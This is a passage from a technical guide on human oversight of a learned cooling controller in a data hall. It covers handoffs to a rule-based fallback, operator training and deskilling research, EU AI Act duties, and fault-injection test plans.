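Suppose the control box keeps the hall's valves at least 45% open while the servers are busy. In January the learned controller proposes openings of 50 to 60%, and the box corrects five of the controller's 288 daily settings. By June the owner has installed new servers, and the controller often proposes 20%. The box now raises 90 settings a day to 45%, which happens to be enough to keep the room at 23°C. The temperature chart looks healthy, although for about a third of the day the room stays cool only because of the 45% minimum. When the load rises further and 45% is no longer enough, the room warms and the controller seems to have failed suddenly.

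The number of corrections would have revealed the decline months earlier. The box should therefore record both the setting the controller proposed and the setting the box sent to the valves. The operator needs to see the difference between the two.

A good controller can hide failing equipment in the same way. Suppose a filter in the chilled-water pipe clogs, so that the flow falls each month by 5% of its original value. The valves start 60% open, and cooling is proportional to flow multiplied by valve opening. To keep the room at 22°C, the controller opens the valves to 75% after four months and to 100% after eight. In the ninth month the valves cannot open any further, so the plant removes only 92% of the heat and the room reaches 27°C in about two hours.

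For eight months the problem was visible in the valve opening but not in the temperature. A feedback loop would also hide the clogged filter, because it would compensate for it as it does for a jammed valve. An operator who blamed the learned controller in the ninth month and switched the valves to the feedback loop would gain nothing, since the valves were already fully open.

The A330's flight controls had a similar property in alternate law. In an ordinary aircraft, a pilot who loses speed in level flight has to keep pulling the stick further back, and so feels the stall coming. In alternate law, the software held the flight path, so if the thrust was too low, the aircraft could slow down and stall without any movement of the stick. BEA thinks the missing cue may have contributed to the pilot's failure to notice the approaching stall.

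Controllers can also work against each other, as MCAS and the Lion Air pilots did. In the hall, this could happen during a staged return of control, when the learned controller runs one valve and the loop runs the other three. Suppose the loop's target is 22°C and the learned controller's is 23°C, to save energy. The room is colder than the learned controller's target, so the learned controller shuts its valve. The loop then has to open its three valves from 60% to 80%. The room stays at 22°C, but the loop has used half of its valves' remaining travel to compensate for the shut valve. Operators can recognise the conflict by one shut valve beside three mostly open ones. Giving both controllers the same target removes it.

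### Four checks for the cooling plant

In the takeover timeline, the hall's operator had two minutes to find out what had failed, which is enough time to follow a short fixed sequence of steps but not to read every alarm. On Air France 447, reading the list of messages took the crew's attention away from the flight path. If the room is above 24°C, the operator should first open the valves fully. This uses some energy but gives the operator more time if the chillers are working.

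1. Who has control? The operator reads the control box's own record and then checks that the valves are following that controller's commands, because the two can disagree, as they did in the hotel system.
2. What changed? Likely answers are a software update, new servers, a repair, unusual weather or an earlier handoff. The operator compares today's valve opening with the usual opening for the same load.
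3. What does an independent sensor say? The wall thermometer will do, but not a temperature that a model has estimated from the other readings.
4. Which assumption has broken? Either controller relies on true readings, on valves that move when told to, and on a plant that responds as it did before. The learned controller also relies on conditions like those in its records.

Suppose the room is at 23.2°C and the learned controller has opened the valves to 95%, when 60% is normal. The box confirms the valve position and that the learned controller has control. New servers went in yesterday, so the operator suspects that the controller is facing conditions it can't handle. The wall thermometer also shows 23.2°C, which rules out a false reading. But the servers are drawing no more power than last week, and the water flow is 30% below normal. The assumption about the plant no longer holds. The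 controller is responding correctly to a weak pump or a blocked pipe, and the operator should cut the server load and send someone to look at the pump. An operator who had stopped at the second check would have taken control from a component that was working properly.

The answer to the fourth question determines which row applies in the table of degraded conditions. If the operator can't answer it within two minutes, the valves should stay open and the row for the worst fault that fits the evidence should apply to the hall. The operator should also write down every symptom and every switch they moved, including those that seem unimportant, because the next shift may meet the same fault.

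### Displays, mode confusion and reliance

Mode confusion occurs when a person believes that a system is in one mode while it is in another. Displaying the current mode is an obvious but limited remedy, as Air France 447 shows. The co-pilot who was not flying read the change to alternate law aloud, but the pilot at the controls may still not have understood it. Pilots commonly believed that the aircraft couldn't stall, which was true only in normal law. The message also didn't identify which protections were lost, and some remained.

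A status display should therefore give the consequence as well as the name of the mode. "Loop controls the valves; learned controller off since 14:05; nothing will shed load automatically" is more informative to the hall's operator than "fallback mode 2". Showing changes matters at least as much as showing the current state. The A330 showed when the flight director's target had changed, but only in a mode indicator that BEA thinks the pilots would have struggled to read under that workload.

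A display of remaining margin would show the operator how long they have to act. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues) describes one such measure for electricity grids, the "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. Suppose the hall is at 24.5°C and warming by 0.5°C a minute, so it reaches 27°C in five minutes. Shutting down servers takes two minutes to work, so the operator has three minutes to decide on it. Opening the valves by hand takes six minutes, counting the walk and the arrival of cold water, so the last time to decide on that was a minute ago. A display of temperature alone would not show the operator that it is too late to rely on the valves.

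The countdown also has to allow for the possibility that the learned controller will shut the valves. A room at 24.5°C and warming by 0.2°C a minute has more than 12 minutes left at that rate, but only five if the valves shut, so the display should show both figures.

BEA similarly suggested that giving pilots a picture of the angle of attack, the aircraft's energy and its flight envelope would help them make sense of a stall warning. This is plausible, but neither an accident report nor a paper on future grid control can show that such a display works, because that requires comparing operators who face the same fault with and without it. In KNKT's simulation of the Lion Air flight, the pilots said that calls from air traffic control distracted them and added significantly to their workload. The simulation was a reconstruction, not a controlled trial, but it is a reason to test any new display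 while operators are also handling calls.

Evidence about displaying a model's uncertainty is no firmer. Gaube and colleagues think that showing uncertainty, along with explanations of the model's output, may be necessary for good oversight. But they also cite research in which people missed wrong outputs or failed to intervene effectively, and write that the conditions for effective oversight "are yet to be understood". An uncertainty display could do harm if the figure is wrong. Neural networks often assign high confidence to wrong outputs, and an operator who sees "98% certain" beside a bad valve setting has a reason to leave it alone.

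Over-reliance means following a component that is wrong, and under-reliance means ignoring or overriding one that is right. The pilot of Air France 447 probably did both within the same minute, when he followed the misleading flight director and doubted the correct stall warning. This suggests that they are not fixed traits of an operator, although people often discuss them that way. He had some grounds for each. The flight director's bars were green, stood in the centre of his display and had come back after vanishing, while the stall warning had sounded briefly and stopped, and pilots almost never met it in training or in flight.

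General advice to trust the software more, or less, wouldn't have helped him. Gaube and colleagues set the goal as intervening on wrong outputs while relying on a system that is working well, and they treat this as harder than taking over after a failure or spotting an error. It is harder because intervening can also do harm. When a learned controller is right nearly all the time, most settings that look odd to the operator will be correct, for the same reason that most alarms about rare failures are false. Overriding all of these settings will make the hall run worse, but an operator who accepts them all is only signing off on them. Gaube and colleagues warn that such an arrangement gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

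The hall's operator can avoid both habits by deciding whether to trust a particular reading under particular conditions. The operator may be right to trust the learned controller at 22°C with the old servers, but not at 26°C with the new ones. The operator can trust the loop as long as its thermometer agrees with the one on the wall.

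## Training operators

The hall's operator will rarely see either controller go wrong during ordinary work. If the learned controller is unreliable in 1 hour in 1,000, an operator who works 1,800 hours a year is on duty for about two of those hours, and may not notice the problem in either. The feedback loop is on standby for most of the year, so the operator sees even less of it. Training therefore has to expose operators to failures of both controllers.

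A sensible programme starts by teaching operators how each controller works and where it has failed. They then study cases in which one controller is right and the other wrong, practise handoffs in both directions, work some shifts with the learned controller off, and take a refresher after each update. The evidence comes from pilots, drivers, doctors and people doing online tasks, so an owner has to judge how well it applies to a cooling plant.

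### How each controller works

An operator can learn how the loop works by calculating its output. In the retuned loop, the valve opening is 5% for each degree of error plus the integral term. If the integral term is 50% and the room is at 25°C, the loop opens the valves to 65%. The instructor then asks for the same calculation with the thermometer stuck at 22°C, which gives only 50%.

Operators can't do these sums for the learned controller, so they need to know which inputs it reads, how often it chooses a setting and which conditions its records cover. A chart can show the coverage by plotting a dot for every hour in the records, with outdoor temperature on one axis and server load on the other. If the corner for 35°C and full load is empty, the operator can see that the controller has no records of those conditions.

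Even brief instruction seems to help. Forster, Hergeth and colleagues (2019), in *User Education in Automated Driving*, gave 24 people one of three introductions before they used an automated car in a simulator. Those who had an owner's manual or an interactive tutorial understood and operated the automation better than those who had only generic information. With an average of eight people per group, the experiment is too small to show whether the manual or the tutorial works better. It also tested people soon after the lesson, but an operator may need the knowledge a year later.

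### Where each controller has failed

The best teaching material is the hall's own log of handoffs, near misses and corrected settings. For each case, the operator should see the readings as they appeared at the time and decide what to do before learning what happened. The cases should include failures of the loop, or the operator will come to think the loop never fails.

People learn some patterns of AI error much more easily than others. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong. In its experiments, online workers repeatedly chose whether to accept an AI's recommendation, and feedback on each choice let them work out where the AI erred. They did better when a short rule could describe the errors, when the AI erred consistently in the cases the rule covered, and when each case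 had fewer features to consider.

Suppose the hall's controller always sets the valves too low when it is above 33°C outside and the new servers are busy. An operator could learn that in an afternoon. If the controller instead errs in only one such hour out of three, and only with certain combinations of fan speed and humidity, most operators probably won't learn the pattern. An owner choosing between two equally accurate controllers therefore has a reason to prefer the one whose errors are easier to describe. If nobody can describe the errors, more training is unlikely to help, and the owner should rely on the control box's limits instead.

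### Paired cases

In a real fault, the operator often has to choose between the controllers. Suppose the loop's thermometer reads 25°C, and the proposed valve opening is 65% from the loop and 30% from the learned controller. The room may actually be at 22°C, in which case the loop's thermometer has drifted and the learned controller is right. Or the room may really be at 25°C, and the learned controller is wrong about the new servers. The proposals are the same either way, so the operator can tell which controller is right only by reading the wall thermometer.

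The collection also needs cases in which both controllers are right and cases in which neither can help, such as a failed pump. Otherwise trainees will learn that one of the two is always wrong, and will look for a fault even when the hall is running normally.

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2022) tested teaching by example. Online workers answered questions that required combining facts from several passages, with an AI's help. An algorithm picked examples that represented the AI's strengths and weaknesses, and the workers tried to form guidelines from them about when to rely on it. Their performance improved if they drew the right lessons. An instructor in the hall should therefore ask the operator to state a rule after each pair of cases, and correct it if it is wrong. For example, an operator could easily but wrongly conclude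 from the pair above that the learned controller shouldn't be trusted in summer.

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), a later study by Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, used an algorithm to find groups of cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model then described each group in words. People who learned these descriptions beforehand became about 5% more accurate at detecting traffic lights in images that were hard to read. The training didn't clearly help in a question-answering task. People who received no training but saw advice during the task on whether to trust the AI became slower and less accurate, so an owner shouldn't expect on-screen advice to replace training.

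These are modest gains on low-stakes tasks. The participants also had only one AI to judge, and could fall back on their own reading of the image or text. None of them had to choose between a learned component and a rule-based controller. Paired cases like those described for the hall are therefore a reasonable but untested extension of the method.

### Scoring the operator's choices

If the learned controller's settings are right in 95 of 100 cases, an operator who accepts every setting without looking is right 95% of the time. A careful operator who accepts 90% of the right settings and rejects 60% of the wrong ones makes 85.5 correct decisions on the 95 right settings and 3 on the 5 wrong ones. The total is 88.5%, so the careful operator is worse when judged by accuracy alone.

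But accepting a wrong setting, which may overheat the servers, is much worse than rejecting a right one, which wastes some energy. Suppose rejecting a right setting does 1 unit of harm and accepting a wrong one does 20. The operator who accepts everything lets 5 wrong settings through, causing 5 × 20 = 100 units of harm. The careful operator rejects 9.5 right settings and accepts 2 wrong ones, causing 9.5 + 2 × 20 = 49.5 units.

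| Operator | Right settings accepted | Wrong settings rejected | Correct decisions | Cost per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100 |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 5% | 95 |
| Careful | 90% | 60% | 88.5% | 49.5 |
| More suspicious | 80% | 80% | 80% | 39 |

The more suspicious operator is less accurate than the careful one but has a lower cost. Neither accuracy nor cost is a complete measure of skill. An operator who rejects everything has a slightly lower cost than one who accepts everything, though neither has looked at any readings, and one who tossed a coin would have a cost of 97.5. The gap between two rates distinguishes the careful operator, who rejects 60% of wrong settings but only 10% of right ones.

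The careful operator does better than the one who accepts everything only if a wrong acceptance does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as a wrong rejection (9.5 ÷ 3). The calculation also assumes that the operator does something better after rejecting a wrong setting. If the operator instead passes the valves to a loop with a stuck thermometer, the rejection still counts as correct in the table, but the hall overheats anyway.

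The owner should therefore record four things for each trainee:

- the share of right settings accepted
- the share of wrong settings rejected
- what the trainee did after each rejection
- how long each decision took

The owner can work out the cost afterwards, and work it out again if the price of a failure changes.

A test that copies normal service would contain too few failures to measure reliably how often an operator catches them. Only 5 in 100 ordinary cases have wrong settings. If an operator rejects 3 of those 5, the measured rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. If the operator rejects 30 out of 50 wrong settings, the rate is the same but the interval narrows to between 45% and 74%. The test should therefore contain far more failures than normal service does. The owner can then estimate performance in the hall by weighting the operator's rates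 for right and wrong settings by the 95-to-5 split.

Trainees who expect half the settings to be wrong will probably reject more of them than they would on a quiet night. The instructor can check for this by also running some long sessions in which only one or two settings are wrong.

### Handoffs in both directions

A trainee should first practise takeovers one at a time, in a known order. In one exercise the control box fails with the valves shut, and the trainee has ten minutes to restore the cooling by hand. Once the trainee can manage this, the instructor should stop announcing which takeover comes next.

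In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018) tested whether unpredictable practice prepares pilots for surprises. Twenty pilots practised dealing with control problems in a simulator, using a model of an aircraft that most of them hardly knew. Ten practised in a predictable way with little variation, and the other ten met varied problems without knowing what to expect. Both groups then faced a surprise that required them to apply what they had learned to a new situation, and the pilots with the unpredictable training handled it better. The groups were small and the test came shortly after the practice, but the result bears directly on degraded modes, because the fault that operators face is rarely the one they practised.

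For the hall, the instructor could pick a condition at random from the nine in the table of degraded conditions and vary the starting temperature. Trainees who only practise taking over will learn that it is always the right response, so some sessions should contain no fault, or only a false alarm for which the trainee should leave control where it is.

Practice may also weaken the link between trust and slow reactions. In *Fully Automated Driving*, Payre, Cestac and Delhomme (2016) gave 69 drivers either simple or more elaborate practice with an automated car in a simulator. When the drivers later had to take over in an emergency, those in the simple-practice group who trusted the automation more tended to react more slowly. The elaborate-practice group showed no such correlation. A correlation within a group of about 35 people is weak evidence of a cause, but it suggests that an owner should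 pay particular attention to trainees who are confident but have had little practice.

Operators need separate exercises on returning control to the learned controller, which neither of these experiments covers. In one exercise, the learned controller loses control of the valves on a 35°C afternoon while the new servers are busy. At midnight the room has been below 22.5°C for half an hour, every reading is arriving and the screen shows a prompt to approve the return. The forecast for the next day is 36°C. The correct decision is to leave the loop in control, because the cause has gone away only for the night. Another exercise can present the same screen after a repaired network fault, when approving the return is correct, so that a trainee who always approves or always refuses will get one of the two wrong.

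Evidence is scarcest for the three-way choice that the hall's operator faces. Landman's pilots had no second controller to hand the aircraft to, and Payre's drivers could only take the wheel themselves, so neither experiment shows whether practice helps people decide when to pass control from learned software to rule-based software, when to do the reverse, and when to keep control themselves.

### Working with the learned controller off

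Operators retain some skills better than others after years of using automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked 16 airline pilots to fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more frequent and more serious problems with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. The researchers suggest that pilots retain these mental skills better if they stay mentally engaged while the automation flies.

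In the hall, operators will probably remember how to open a valve by hand. They are more likely to lose the ability to estimate how many minutes remain, notice that a reading can't be true, or choose which computing work to move. Practice without the learned controller should concentrate on those three skills.

#### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most discussed evidence that people get worse at working alone once they have AI comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. From then on, the examination date determined whether the AI was on or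 off.

The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the tool arrived. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after that point, to give the doctors time to get used to the tool. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the tool arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

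The fall was clearer on some measures than on others. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

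The main weakness is the before-and-after design, because other things changed besides the AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection through fatigue or shorter examinations. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so they couldn't check this. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

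The examinations with AI give some support to these doubts. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the 28.4% before the AI arrived, though the difference could be chance. Trials have usually found that such tools raise detection, by an average of about 8 percentage points in a meta-analysis the study cites. Either something else lowered detection that winter, both with and without AI, or the doctors became less attentive in general. Budzyń and colleagues instead conclude that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because AI had already made the doctors in their comparison groups worse.

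*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study other than that of Budzyń and colleagues that directly measured skill without AI after people had used AI routinely, and it treats their result as an early signal. Budzyń and colleagues ask for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work with and without exposure to AI, in random order.

#### The Norwegian trial

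A prospective trial has since found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before, during and after the use of AI, across 5,013 examinations. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't need laboratory results.

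| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. After it was turned off, their results were about the same as before they had used it, after adjustment for differences between patients, so they had neither lost skill nor clearly learned from the AI. The experienced doctors' results didn't change significantly at any stage.

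The trial can't rule out a small loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a growth to a 12% rise. A fall as large as the Polish estimate of 31% therefore looks unlikely for them, though the two studies measured different things. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. These less experienced doctors may also have improved with ordinary experience over the long trial, which could have hidden a loss.

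The timing may explain much of the disagreement. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would fit both Osmani's idea of changed habits and a mammogram experiment, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, in which readers detected less when they expected AI support.

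Beginners who train with AI may never acquire the skill in the first place. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had learned with AI to those who had learned conventionally, and concluded that training with AI improved the quality of later colonoscopies. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors.

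#### Shifts without AI in the hall

The hall is more like the Polish centres than the Norwegian centres once they no longer had the AI, because the learned controller runs on nearly every shift and the operator has to cope on the occasional day when it fails. On such a day, even a temporary lapse in attention would matter, since the operator has only minutes to recover from it.

Switching the learned controller off for one eight-hour shift a month would cost the owner $24 each time in lost energy savings, or $288 a year. That is cheap, but the Polish results suggest it may not be enough practice. Those doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI after it was introduced, so if they did lose skill, regular work without AI didn't prevent it. Operators probably also need to check how well they perform. During the shift, the operator could write down an estimate of the room's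 temperature in ten minutes' time, or of the valve opening the load requires, and then compare it with what happens.

When the learned controller is off for an ordinary shift, the conventional control loop still runs the valves, so the operator practises monitoring a different controller rather than setting the valves by hand. A doctor whose AI is off has no rule-based software to fall back on and must find the adenomas unaided. The colonoscopy studies therefore can't show how much skill people lose when a conventional fallback handles most of the task. To practise manual control, the operator could set one valve by hand for part of the shift while the loop runs the other three and compensates for mistakes.

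### After an update

Updating a learned controller to a more accurate version can make its operator's decisions worse. Suppose the old version was right in 95 of 100 cases, and the operator had learned to recognise all 5 errors. The new version is right in 97 because it fixes 4 of those errors but makes 2 new ones in cases that the old version handled correctly. An operator who still judges by the old pattern will accept the 2 new errors and reject the 4 corrected settings. On the earlier cost scale, the operator's mistakes total 0 with the old version and 2 × 20 + 4 = 44 with the new one.

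Bansal, Nushi and colleagues found this effect in experiments for another 2019 paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. Updates that improved the AI's performance could reduce the performance of the person and the AI together. The paper proposes measuring how compatible an update is with what users have learned:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

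For the hall's update this is 93 ÷ 95, or about 98%, yet the 2 new errors account for 40 of the 44 units of cost. The researchers also found, using three datasets from high-stakes decisions, that standard training methods don't produce compatible updates. They propose penalising new errors during training more heavily than errors that users already know about.

An owner can use the same comparison to design a refresher. Before the update goes live, the owner runs both versions on the same records and picks out the cases where one is right and the other wrong. The operator should practise especially on these cases, of which there are 6 per 100 in the example. This assumes the records include the conditions that matter. If they contain no heatwave, the comparison will not show how either version behaves in one.

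Refresher training can't keep up with a controller that retrains every night, as the one in the Trane trials did. The owner could keep the nightly retraining but let a new version control the valves only once a quarter, or could allow nightly changes and stop relying on operators to recognise the controller's errors. Operators also need a refresher after a loop is retuned or a pump is replaced, since either change can make their old rules wrong.

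### What the guidance and the law require

CISA lists two risks besides the loss of manual skill. Staff may misread an AI system's output and take the wrong action, and they may lack the expertise to fix the system when it malfunctions. The agency advises owners to teach the basics of AI and threat modelling (working out how someone could attack or misuse the system). Staff should learn to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings, or their own senses. An operator in the hall could, for example, feel the chilled-water pipe. Staff should also know what to do if the output is invalid.

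CISA also calls for written procedures for normal work, interventions and incidents, and suggests that operators ask for a clear explanation of how the AI system reached its outputs. Its section on educating staff does not specify how many hours of training staff need, how often they need refreshers, or what standard trainees must reach.

Sharma and Pursiainen similarly call for substantial investment in simulation-based training and exercises, but offer no trial of either.

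The EU AI Act is binding, and amendments known as the Digital Omnibus changed some of its training provisions on 27 July 2026. Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the European Commission proposed dropping this duty, but the legislators kept a weaker version. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) explains that the law requires no particular outcome, so in practice an organisation would document its training but wouldn't have to certify each person's competence. The duty covers suppliers of AI systems and organisations that use them, and extends to other people who operate the systems on their behalf. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has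 been published* adds that the measures should take people's technical knowledge into account.

Articles 14 and 26 are stricter but apply only to high-risk systems. Article 14 is mainly about design. The supplier must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, stop it safely and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Omnibus left the competence and training duties in place.

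These duties do not apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include critical infrastructure. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028. Both dates are fixed, even if technical standards are late.

The owner of the data hall can't be certain that Articles 14 and 26 will apply. Under the Act, AI used in infrastructure is high-risk when it is a safety component in managing services such as electricity supply or critical digital infrastructure. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. A controller meant to save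 energy doesn't meet the first part of this definition, but it might meet the second if its failure could ruin the servers.

Legal 500 notes that the Act covers a high-risk system already in service before the deadline only if its design later changes significantly. An owner who installs the learned controller in 2026 might therefore have no duties under Article 26 until a major redesign, although Article 4 already applies.

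## Testing and rehearsing handoffs

A well-trained operator can't keep the hall from overheating if the alarm doesn't sound or a valve sticks. The owner therefore has to test the whole handoff, from the fault until the room is stable, before the learned controller goes into service. The first tests should run in simulation, where overheating does no damage. Later tests use real hardware, and the final ones use the working hall.

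### Injecting faults in simulation

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to find out how a system responds. In a simulated hall, a test program can freeze a thermometer's reading, drop messages or shut the valves thousands of times. It also has to vary when the fault occurs, because timing can determine whether a fault is harmless or dangerous.

Suppose a power dip restarts the control box while the valves are shut, and the restart takes three minutes. If the room starts at 22°C, it is at 23.5°C when the box comes back, and the loop can still take over at 24.5°C as planned. If the room starts at 24.4°C, it is already at 25.9°C when the box comes back. The box and the loop then need their usual five minutes to stop the rise, so the room can reach 28.4°C. The restart is dangerous only when the room starts above 23°C. If the room is that warm 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance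 that none of 100 restarts at random moments will be a dangerous one.

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, ran into this problem with driving software from Nvidia and Baidu. Over several weeks they injected 5,000 random faults and caused no safety hazard. The software usually replaced a wrong value within a fraction of a second, and at most moments the car had room to spare. They then built a statistical model of how a fault would spread through the software and change the car's motion. For each fault and moment, it estimated

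safety margin = distance the car can travel without a collision − distance it needs to stop

and picked out the cases where the margin was positive before the fault and zero or negative after it. Simulating all 98,400 faults on the team's list would have taken 615 days. The model picked 561 of them in under four hours, and 460 of those did cause a hazard. They occurred in only 68 of 7,200 scenes. In one case, another car had changed lanes and cut the margin from 20 metres to 2 just before the fault opened the throttle.

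The contrast is a little exaggerated, because the random faults included single-bit errors in a processor, which are milder than the corrupted commands in the targeted search. Nobody simulated the full list, so the number of dangerous faults the search missed is also unknown. But the method carries over easily to the hall, where the margin is 27°C minus the highest temperature the room could reach. The owner should inject most faults when that margin is small, such as at 24.4°C with the server load rising. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly places faulty high-level commands near restricted zones and decision points, to test whether the monitor reacts while recovery is still possible.

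The tests also need cases in which the fallback should do nothing. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes driving simulations that included cases with and without a need to intervene. To simulate a learned driver failing to see an obstacle, the researchers recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the learned driver alone crashed in all ten runs, while two versions with a safety layer never crashed. With the obstacle in the next lane, no version crashed, but in an example run the older safety layer stopped the car unnecessarily, while the newer one used lane information and finished the route. Testing only with the obstacle in the car's lane would have missed this difference. The simulations assumed working sensors and stationary obstacles, so they did not test a handoff after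 a sensor fails.

### From the test bench to the working hall

CISA recommends starting on equipment built for testing, moving to more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then testing in production. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the hall's control box and a real valve motor are set up on a bench, while a computer simulates the room and supplies the temperature readings. This can expose faults that a pure simulation leaves out, such as a control box that takes three minutes to restart instead of the one minute listed in its manual. The owner can then test the real hall before the servers arrive, using electric heaters to supply the heat.

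The last stage is a live drill, in which an instructor switches off the learned controller without warning the operator on shift. Staff should know that such drills happen, but not when. The drill should take place only when both chillers are working and the weather is mild, and a second person with authority to end it should stand by the valves.

The hardest drill to run safely is the manual takeover with the control box off and the valves shut. At full load, the room would reach 27°C in the ten minutes the operator needs. At half load it warms by only 0.25°C a minute and reaches 24.5°C, so the operator can finish. If something goes wrong, the person at the valves needs four minutes to restore the cooling, which adds 1°C. If the drill is stopped at 25.5°C, the room peaks at 26.5°C, half a degree below the limit. The owner can use the takeover time measured in the drill to calculate the temperature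 the room would reach at full load.

*Simulation in the clinical setting*, a paper on drills in working hospitals, explains that unannounced mock emergencies test the system as well as the staff. It also warns that busy wards may have to cancel the drills and that someone may leave dummy medication behind. In the hall, an instructor could similarly forget to release a frozen reading, so every drill should end with a check that the injected fault is gone.

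### A test matrix for the cooling plant

The table of degraded conditions has nine single conditions and 36 pairs. Testing each at three starting temperatures, with the operator present and absent, makes 270 cases. At half an hour each, they would take 135 hours on the bench, which runs in real time, but less than an hour and a half in a simulator running 100 times faster. The owner can simulate all of them, run a selection like the one below on the bench, and limit live drills to cases that can't damage the servers.

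| Type | What the tester does | Who should hold control | The test passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fault | Cuts the network | Loop | The loop takes over within a minute and the valves don't jump |
| Single fault | Makes the learned controller shut the valves | Loop, from 24.5°C | The room stays at or below 27°C |
| Single fault | Makes the loop's thermometer read 2°C low | Learned controller | The operator learns within a minute that the fallback is unavailable |
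| Partial fault | Blocks half the network messages at random | Loop | There is one handoff, and no return while messages are missing |
| No fault | Starts a computing job that warms the room by 1°C | Learned controller | There is no handoff |
| Combined faults | Jams one valve, then makes the learned controller shut the others | Loop on three valves, operator on the fourth | The loop takes over at 23.5°C |
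| Combined faults | Cuts the network while the loop's thermometer is out | Safe stop by program | The servers shut down before 27°C |
| Fault during a handoff | Cuts power to the valve motors as the loop takes over | Safe stop by program | The room stays at or below 27°C |
| Fault during a handoff | Restores the network after three minutes and delivers an old setting | Loop | The box discards the setting |
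| No operator | Stops one chiller and leaves every message unanswered | Loop for the valves, program for server load | The program starts shedding work at 25°C |
| No operator | Stops the control box at night | Safe stop by program | The servers shut down although the box is off |

In the valve-motor test, the peak temperature depends on how the control box checks for the fault. The room is at 25.0°C when the loop takes over. If the box checks whether the valves have moved, it finds the fault within a minute, the servers shut down in two more, and the room peaks at 26.5°C. If the box waits to check whether the temperature stops rising, the room reaches 28.5°C. The last test fails if the shutdown program runs in the control box, a mistake that is easy to make and hard to notice on a diagram.

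The table includes a partial fault because real systems often fail only in part. Lalmahomed, West and colleagues (2019), in an abstract for the *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*, describe an eight-hour loss of electronic records in a London intensive care unit. The unit had one backup for a server failure and another for a network failure, but the network failed only partly, so staff took longer to work out which fault they had.

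### What to measure

The owner should set a limit for each of five measures before the tests begin:

- Missed handoffs are the share of tests needing a handoff in which none happened, or in which it came too late.
- False switches are handoffs in tests that needed none. In service, the owner counts them per 1,000 hours.
- Time to stable control runs from the fault until the room has stopped warming and stayed within 0.5°C of its target for ten minutes. It is longer than takeover time.
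- The largest excursion is the highest temperature in any test. An average would hide the one test that reached 27.3°C.
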